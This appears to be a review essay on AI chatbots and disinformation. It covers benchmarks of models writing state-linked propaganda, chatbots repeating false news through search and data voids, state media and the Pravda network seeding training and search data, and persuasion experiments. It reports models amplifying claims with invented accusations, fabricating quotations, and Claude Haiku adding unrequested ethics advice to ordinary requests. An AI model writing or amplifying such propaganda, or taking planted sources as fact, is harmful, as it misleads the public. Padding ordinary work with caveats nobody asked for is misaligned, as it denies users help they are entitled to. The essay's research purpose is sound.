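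Many of these requests would be ordinary if the claims in them were true. People complain online about politicians accused of misusing campaign funds, and a chatbot that refused to help them would obstruct normal politics. Williams and colleagues do not argue that models should refuse all such requests. They think developers are unlikely to solve the problem by changing the model alone, and that companies may learn more from patterns of use than from a single prompt.

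Some models comply even when the user openly asks for propaganda. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) tested such requests on 1,000 subjects taken from news articles and used a classifier to check the results. The classifier labelled 99% of the texts from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. Three other OpenAI models, GPT-4, o1 and o3, refused, as did Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate for GPT-4o was still 99% when a system prompt told it to be factual and not to produce propaganda.

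GPT-4o used about four times as many appeals to fear as human propagandists did, and three times as many appeals to national or group loyalty. Further training had a much stronger effect than the system prompt. Jose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same subject, marking the neutral one as preferred and the propagandistic one as rejected. The classifier identified 77% of the model's output as propaganda before this training, 28% after direct preference optimisation and 10% after a related method, ORPO. A model trained this way might also write weaker campaign speeches or charity appeals, since honest persuasion also uses fear and loyalty.

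An investigation described in *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (Sood, 2026) found that the biggest chatbots could still produce convincing fake news, and that ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate.

### InfoOps Bench

The most detailed recent test is *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that researchers at pattrn.ai update every week with claims from real influence operations. As of July 2026, it has results for 17 models from eight developers. The researchers' monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from media outlets, officials and other sources linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software extracts individual claims and removes duplicates. A language model then rates how harmful each claim would be if it were false and many people believed it, and only claims with high ratings can enter the benchmark.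 Another model fact-checks the claims against mainstream news and fact-checking sites.

Each week, the researchers sample 50 claims and ask every model for social media content that promotes them. They use four framings, from a plain request to one that gives the model a professional role that might make promoting the claim seem legitimate. They never tell the model where the claim came from or whether it is true. The models complied most often with the plain request, so a propagandist would not have needed an elaborate pretext.

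A smaller language model, Mistral Small 3.1, judges the answers. If an answer contains the claim, the judge assigns the answer to one of three classes. Suppose the claim is that a government is hiding deaths from a vaccine. A post that repeats this preserves the claim, and one that adds an invented death toll or a fake leaked report amplifies it. A post containing only a request for the government to publish more safety data attenuates the claim, because most of the harmful content is gone. The compliance rate is the share of answers that preserve or amplify the claim. The judge also records whether each answer identifies the claim as false or doubtful.

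| Model | Compliance | Amplified | Preserved | Attenuated | Questioned the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 12.8% | 20.0% | 80.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 24.5% | 13.7% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% | 35.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.1% | 0.2% | 48.9% | 30.1% | 61.9% |
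| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.6% | 0.1% | 53.5% | 24.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | 17.3% | 44.4% | 2.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 62.3% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 65.7% | 2.1% | 63.6% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 15.8% | 50.7% | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 4.2% | 62.4% | 4.6% | 28.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 75.6% | 6.1% | 69.5% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
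| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 9.5% | 68.8% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 87.9% | 66.5% | 21.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 88.6% | 63.5% | 25.1% | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 28.5% | 6.9% | 3.7% |

The judge's compliance labels matched human labels 92.3% of the time, so the one-point difference between Haiku and Sonnet means little. The gap between the Claude and Ministral models is far too large for labelling errors to explain. The judge is a Mistral model but gave the Ministral models the worst results, so there is no obvious bias towards its own developer.

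A model can avoid spreading a claim without refusing the request. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but it never amplified a claim, and it weakened 35.4% of them. In about a fifth of its answers, the post apparently left the claim out. The Ministral models made most claims worse. In one example from an earlier run, Ministral 8B added an accusation about turning deadly pathogens into weapons, so a user would get new disinformation as well as new wording.

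Quelle and colleagues found that size did not explain the differences in compliance. The three Ministral models have nearly the same compliance rate, though they range from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic's small Haiku model complied slightly less often than the larger Opus 5, but the previous Opus model complied only about 3% of the time. The paper lists parameter counts for only five of the 17 models, so this is not a clean test of size. But compliance rates cluster by developer, which suggests that training choices matter more.

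### Recognising harm or avoiding politics

A low compliance rate could mean that a model detects harmful claims, or only that it refuses political requests in general. Quelle and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate these explanations. The first used 50 harmless facts about the same countries and topics, such as France hosting the 2024 Summer Olympics. The second used 50 factual statements critical of China, including one about the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. The table gives compliance rates for some of the models.

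| Model | State-linked claims | Harmless claims | Factual criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
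| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku's low compliance rate on state-linked claims is partly a result of general caution, since it complied with only 70% of the harmless claims. It often added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as attenuation, so some users would still have received a usable post. But general caution cannot explain the whole result, because if Haiku had treated all political claims alike, it would have complied with about 70% of the state-linked ones too, not 9%.

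The harmless claims are also much less controversial than the state-linked ones, so a model that avoids only controversy could show the same gap. The statements about China control for this better, because they are controversial but true. Haiku complied with 55% of them and Opus 5 with 83%. Both rates are far higher than those for state-linked claims, which is fairly good evidence that these models respond to something besides controversy.

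However, the models may be responding to how unfamiliar a claim is. They had no web search, and many of the state-linked claims were new, whereas the events at Tiananmen Square are well documented in pretraining data. A model that declines to promote claims it cannot confirm would do well on the benchmark, but it might also refuse to help with a true story published that morning. Testing the models on true claims that are new and controversial would show how often this happens.

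DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted two thirds of the state-linked claims, yet its compliance fell from 96% on harmless claims to 18% on factual criticism of China. Kimi K3's compliance fell from 88% on harmless claims to 24% on the criticism, partly because a filter run by its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests before the model could answer. Kimi's relatively low compliance with state-linked claims may therefore reflect political censorship as well as safety training. Not every Chinese model shows this pattern, since GLM 5.2 complied with 92% of the critical statements.

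### How far the results apply

InfoOps Bench uses only English, which probably makes the models look safer than they are in other languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested models with requests for false articles about many countries in several languages, and native speakers checked whether the models had complied. Compliance was lowest in English and for claims about the United States. It was very high for claims about countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Nepal, whatever the language. A developer who tests only English requests about American politics may therefore be testing the model where its safeguards are strongest.

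Some of the state-linked claims may also be true. Quelle and colleagues exclude claims that their automated fact-check confirms, but they keep those it cannot verify, and the fact-check can make mistakes. Keeping unverified claims is reasonable because influence operations can use true claims, but it means that a model with a high compliance rate does not necessarily write falsehoods at the same rate. The benchmark also measures whether a model is willing to write a post, which may never reach or persuade anyone.

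Even a reliable refusal protects against the misuse of only one model. Gemma 4, Llama 4 Maverick and the Ministral models are open-weight, so a propagandist can run them without a company watching for abuse. Williams and colleagues found that several open models small enough to run on a personal computer produced text about as convincing as that of much larger commercial models. Musser similarly concludes from a cost model that monitoring by companies that offer models online adds little to a propagandist's costs when a usable open model is available.

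## How chatbots repeat false news to people who want the truth

A chatbot that refuses to write propaganda can still repeat it to someone who asks an honest question. From late 2025, pro-Beijing outlets falsely claimed that eight million people in Taiwan had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on this and nine other false claims for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news and rates news sites. Mistral's chatbot Vibe said in English that there was no credible evidence that millions had signed, but when asked the same question in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news outlet.

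To answer a question, a chatbot searches the web, selects pages, writes a reply from them and adds citations. A falsehood can enter at any of these steps, or it can already be in the question.

### The premise of the question

A user who asks "How many people signed?" instead of "Did millions of people sign?" has already assumed that the petition was real. Developers train chat models to answer the question asked, so a model is likely to reply with a number. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin how many people had signed, the chatbot answered that more than a third of the population had, citing the Russian state outlet Sputnik. ChatGPT did better in a separate test by the American public broadcaster NPR, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. It replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited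 data.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a false premise in a question lowers chatbots' accuracy. For two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search multiple-choice questions about details in that day's BBC reports. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly. For part of the test, the researchers changed one fact in each question about the United States and Canada, such as who had made a statement. The four chatbots in this part had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%.

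A chatbot can notice a false premise in a question and still answer incorrectly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% and answered 46% correctly. Grok flagged only 59% but had the best score, because its search often found the right facts. On at least 32% of the questions, Claude flagged the false premise but chose a wrong answer. A reader who saw its reasoning on those questions would have been warned about the false premise, but the accuracy score does not count such warnings.

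### What the search finds

Chatbots depend heavily on search for recent news. They answered 89% to 97% of Suzgun's questions correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it. The researchers had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers from the main test by cause. All three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Share of errors |
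|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant enough | 38.8% |
| The search found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in a format that software could not score | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right page | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or used old information | 1.8% |
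| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

A chatbot that relies on a related page with different details poses a particularly awkward problem, because its answer matches its source. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

Such substitutions help explain why accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

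Legal restrictions also affect which pages a chatbot can use. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and has threatened to sue over unauthorised copying. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and Claude never did, which may reflect how far each company respects such restrictions more than how well its chatbot searches. If reliable publishers block crawlers and propaganda sites allow them, a chatbot that follows the rules has a less reliable selection of pages.

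The selection is worst in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. Lin and Blachez suggest that Taiwanese local news is such a topic, because international media rarely cover it and Chinese state media fill the gap. The chatbots gave false information in 35% of answers about Taiwan-related claims and 20% of answers about claims aimed at the West. Copilot's answer about the petition cited AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees, according to the French government agency Viginum.

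A page can also be reliable but out of date. When someone asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) notes that Copilot's source was a BBC article from 2006.

### Writing the answer and citing sources

A model can also add something that is in none of the pages, commonly a quotation. In an early BBC study that The Decoder describes, 13% of the answers that cited BBC content contained quotations that the chatbot had invented or attributed to the wrong source. Models learn in pretraining that news stories contain quotations, so they can produce one without a source.

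Sometimes the answer contains a caveat that readers may never reach. NPR's test included a question about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The real source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

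Frequent citations don't make a chatbot reliable. In Suzgun's test, GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses but ranked fifth of six in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third. NPR mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Even an accurate citation, such as one to Xinhua's report of the petition, shows only where a claim came from.

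### Why the audits disagree

Published audits report failure rates from about 12% to 45%, largely because their authors asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports the best-known figures. The ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they did not answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the near-doubling in the title. If all the other answers were correct, the correct share of all responses also rose, from 51% to 65%.

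NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions they had previously declined but also exposed them to unreliable sites. This explanation is plausible for most chatbots, but Perplexity was built around web search from the start, and its rate still rose from zero to 46%.

These rates do not apply directly to people who want the truth, because they include cases where a chatbot wrote propaganda on request. Desmarais explains in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* that NewsGuard tested each of ten false claims with a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around safeguards. The 35% figure combines all three, so the rate for the neutral and leading prompts could be anywhere from 2.5%, if every malicious prompt succeeded, to 52.5%, if none did.

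The small sample also makes the ranking of chatbots less certain. Each chatbot gave 30 responses, one to each of three prompts for ten claims, so Claude's rate of 10% represents three false answers and Gemini's 17% represents five.

NewsGuard's July 2026 audit is more informative about honest users, because Lin and Blachez report separate rates without the malicious prompts, 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin. However, ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The gap between languages was also smaller than the gap between claims about Taiwan and claims about the West, which suggests that the supply of reliable reporting matters at least as much as the language. The audit lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0 among the tested versions. Both were far from current, so newer versions may do better.

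NPR and NewsGuard's joint test, also from July 2026, covered 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one for each story, then asked six chatbots all 30 questions. NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

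In a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered ordinary questions about current affairs. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers were inaccurate and 14% lacked context. Fast Forward's *Why Getting Your News from AI Chatbots Is a Bad Idea* reports that Gemini had major problems in about three quarters of its answers, mostly because of its citations. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the average for the other three was about 35%.

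Voting is a hard subject because deadlines and polling places differ between states and counties and change with each election, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), reported for NPR, describes a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. Yet Claude's models were among the least willing to write propaganda in InfoOps Bench.

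| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | False claims in the news, including malicious prompts | Repeating the claim | 18%, plus 31% unanswered |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news, including malicious prompts | Repeating the claim | 35%, none unanswered |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | Pro-China false claims, without malicious prompts | Repeating the claim | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
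| NPR, July 2026 | State-backed false claims, without malicious prompts | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| BBC and EBU, in Tech Brew, 2025 | Current affairs | Any significant problem | 45%, with 20% inaccurate |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Details from the day's BBC news | Choosing the wrong option | 12% |
| McQue, October 2026 | Voting logistics | A wrong or outdated answer | 14% |

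The 12% error rate in Suzgun's test is low partly because the chatbots could choose from five options and because the BBC is easy to find online. When the researchers repeated the test on another day without options, accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70%. Errors are also more likely when events are very recent. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* describes a Forum AI study that found errors in answers to 44% of prompts about breaking news, compared with 26% for subjects that do not change quickly.

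From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing fact-checks of them. In five months, they recorded 39 major errors. For example, Grok presented an unrelated council lease as evidence that preparations for a government office in Manchester had begun before Andy Burnham was elected to Parliament. Full Fact did not report how many answers were correct, so an error rate cannot be calculated.

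Full Fact's other project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, had more favourable results. Staff asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The weaknesses included giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

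For most people, the practical alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, so a 25% failure rate is best judged against how often search engines fail. NPR compared the two by counting only cases in which the user would find no challenge to the falsehood. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines on this measure, while AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked the claims most of the time, but those from Microsoft's Bing usually did not.

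The method may have favoured search engines, since a results page passed if it contained one good link, even if most users would have clicked on another. But a search page shows several sources at once, while a chatbot gives a single answer that users may be less inclined to check.

### What the companies object to

Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The first objection is fair if someone uses the results to estimate how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. Neither NPR nor NewsGuard used a random sample of users' questions, so their rates apply only to people who ask about a false story that is already circulating.

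Several companies also object that researchers did not test the real product. Full Fact used a developer interface, or API, which OpenAI said does not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also said some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in Google's own retests.

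These are reasonable criticisms of Full Fact's method, but Google's retest is weak evidence about what users saw at the time. Full Fact had published its articles by then, so the chatbot on the website could have found the corrections in them. Anthropic raised the same problem about the voting test, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the website.

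Companies can also correct the particular answers an audit exposes. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces summaries for the failed queries NPR shared with the company, and Google said it had updated some responses. Repeating the same questions would therefore show an improvement even if the chatbots were no better at handling new false stories.

### State media in the training data

Search explains only part of the difference between languages, because models also learn from a country's media during pretraining. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens with Chinese state media by comparing the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or selected.

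Researchers found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, only 1.64% of the Chinese collection but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% contained matching passages. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

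The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and random web text had weaker effects. The original model described China as an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democratic country.

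Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with the answers unlabelled and translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. In a comparison of 37 countries, models tended to be more favourable to a government in its own language if the country had less press freedom. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on current models and reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

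Only the Llama experiment shows a causal effect, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles the training of commercial models. The study also measured how favourable answers were, not whether they were false. Still, it shows that a government can influence a chatbot it does not control, even without intending to. State outlets often let anyone read their articles for free, so developers can collect the text more easily.

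However, a model's language does not determine its politics in any simple way. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four open models built on the same base model but further trained for different language communities. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when asked in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly.

### The Pravda network

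Russia may be trying to influence chatbots deliberately. The Pravda network, which began in April 2022, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers on about 150 websites in dozens of languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in a year. Few people seem to read the sites, and one that The Decoder examined had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Researchers therefore suspect that the sites are meant for the crawlers that collect text for search engines and AI training, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

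In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputes both the figure and the explanation. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safeguards, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

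In April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each from several accounts in Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support disinformation. Almost all the citations came from narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered, and questions about widely debunked claims rarely produced any. The researchers conclude that these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, led to the citations, and that successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of question.

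The low rate is good evidence that ordinary questions about Ukraine rarely led these chatbots to repeat Pravda's claims, but it is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. Somebody who wants to influence chatbots has the best chance on subjects that nobody else covers, so a successful campaign could produce the same pattern. The study includes the caveat that people can create data voids artificially. According to Lawfare, some falsehoods reach chatbots by accident and others through deliberate attempts. The timing may also matter, since NewsGuard's report had appeared a month earlier and chatbots could find its correction.

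A more direct test would be to ask the same questions with web search turned off. A Pravda claim that the chatbot still repeated would probably be in its training data, while one that disappeared probably came from the search. Developers need to know the source because they can remove a site from search results immediately, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

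Improving search could reduce ordinary errors more than any other change. If Suzgun's classification is right, eliminating every search failure without causing new errors would raise average accuracy in that test from 88.1% to about 96.6%. One possible improvement is to search in more than one language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found debunkings for him that existed only in Turkish.

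Publishing fact-checks also helps. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and colleagues found that having fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false claims, according to NPR. Full Fact saw a faster effect through search. After it published an article about a fake photograph of a Ryanair plane window, every chatbot that had said the picture was real corrected its answer. But five of the 39 errors Full Fact recorded persisted after publication, and in one case Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

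Blocking unreliable sites could plausibly help, but its effect is harder to evaluate. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. They also filtered Russian text by topic, which could catch copies of the removed material on other sites. Mistral told NewsGuard that Vibe uses vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones, yet Vibe cited Xinhua for the petition. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failures than in its successful debunks, but this does not prove that removing them would help. In a data void, there may be no better sources to replace them.

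Developers can connect a chatbot to an official or specialised source for voting information. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, OpenAI announced that from autumn 2026 ChatGPT would use data from the nonprofit Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and polling places. This should work better than a general web search, because the answers depend on local rules, and somebody has to keep the information about them up to date.

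Chatbots could also decline to answer more often, as they did in 2024. That would prevent some false answers, but NewsGuard's figures suggest it would also prevent many correct ones. Chatbots may do better to identify who is making a doubtful claim, as ChatGPT did with the petition.

Caulfield recommends that users have a chatbot check its answer by asking it to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them. He says the second answer is usually better, but he bases this on extensive use, not a controlled experiment, so it is unclear how often a second attempt corrects a false answer or makes a correct one wrong.

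## Whether machine-written falsehoods reach and persuade people

A false story changes something only if someone produces it, people see it, some of them believe it, and some of those believers act on it. Each step needs its own evidence, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them. Language models have clearly made false stories cheaper to produce, but that doesn't show that more people see, believe or act on them. If an article moves opinion by 10 percentage points among its readers and 1% of voters read it, opinion among all voters moves by 0.1 percentage points.

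### What real operations produced, and who saw it

*Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a *PNAS Nexus* study of a Russian-backed propaganda site that began using generative AI. The AI tools significantly increased the number of articles the site produced, and the articles remained as credible and persuasive as before. The increase in output doesn't necessarily mean that the site reached more people.

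Most of what the public knows about the audiences for machine-written falsehoods comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned for misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one of the more elaborate cases. People in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute's own articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that investigators checked were copies of other people's work.

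The posts typically received few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. A group of related Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but these counts are weak evidence of the reach of machine-written text. OpenAI describes ChatGPT writing posts for one of the channels, and for the others it mentions only logos and summaries of their activity. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far they spread. Operations in this category are active on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences.

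Other operations apparently reached fewer people. OpenAI put a cluster of accounts with apparent links to China in Category One, meaning it used a single platform and showed no sign of spreading further. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators attribute differences in engagement with such campaigns' posts mainly to factors other than the writing, notably the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This fits Musser's point that distribution can cost a propagandist more than writing.

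Threat reports are good evidence that operations of this kind exist, but not of how common they are. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), but that total includes scams and hacking as well as propaganda. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found.

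Investigators can describe only the campaigns they detect, and a propagandist who runs an open-weight model has no account to ban. Even when operators use a commercial chatbot, they may use different models for different parts of the work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so each company sees only part of the campaign. The small audiences in the reports may be typical, or they may belong to operations careless enough to get caught. A ban can also keep an audience small by ending a campaign early.

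### Whether readers believe it

*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and Grossman, 2024) tested whether machine-written propaganda persuades people who read it. American participants read an article by foreign propagandists or one by GPT-3 on the same theme, then reported whether they agreed with its central claim. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the propagandists'.

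A fluent English speaker could improve the results by editing the prompt or discarding the weaker articles. The researchers' policy brief describes the edited articles as, on average, at least as persuasive as the propagandists' own. The abstract of *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* claims equal persuasiveness only under certain conditions. Either way, a model now several generations old could roughly match working propagandists. In Hanks's article for The Debrief, Goldstein warned against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

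Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to a reader's objections. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. If the probability were 50% with a human opponent, it would be about 65% with GPT-4. Without the personal information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

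The experiment had only 150 debates per condition, and the 95% confidence interval for the 81.7% figure runs from 26% to 161%. Much larger experiments found that personal information makes little difference to how persuasive a model is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared people whom a model had tried to persuade with people who had no such conversation. Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.4 points on average.

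The conversations themselves had a much larger effect. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, and GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5. These figures are average shifts along the scale, not the share of people who changed sides. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

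The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide plenty of facts and evidence. This instruction produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

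The additional claims were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points. The model would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with five to six claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. That would mean six to seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

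The inaccurate claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the errors is that a model that has to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a company could train a campaign chatbot to win arguments and end up misinforming voters without intending to.

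This kind of persuasion also does not require the largest models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most convincing, and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, use that reply each time. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### AI against expert persuaders

In later experiments, AI persuaded people better than trained humans did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI models against opponents who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on the same kind of scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more.

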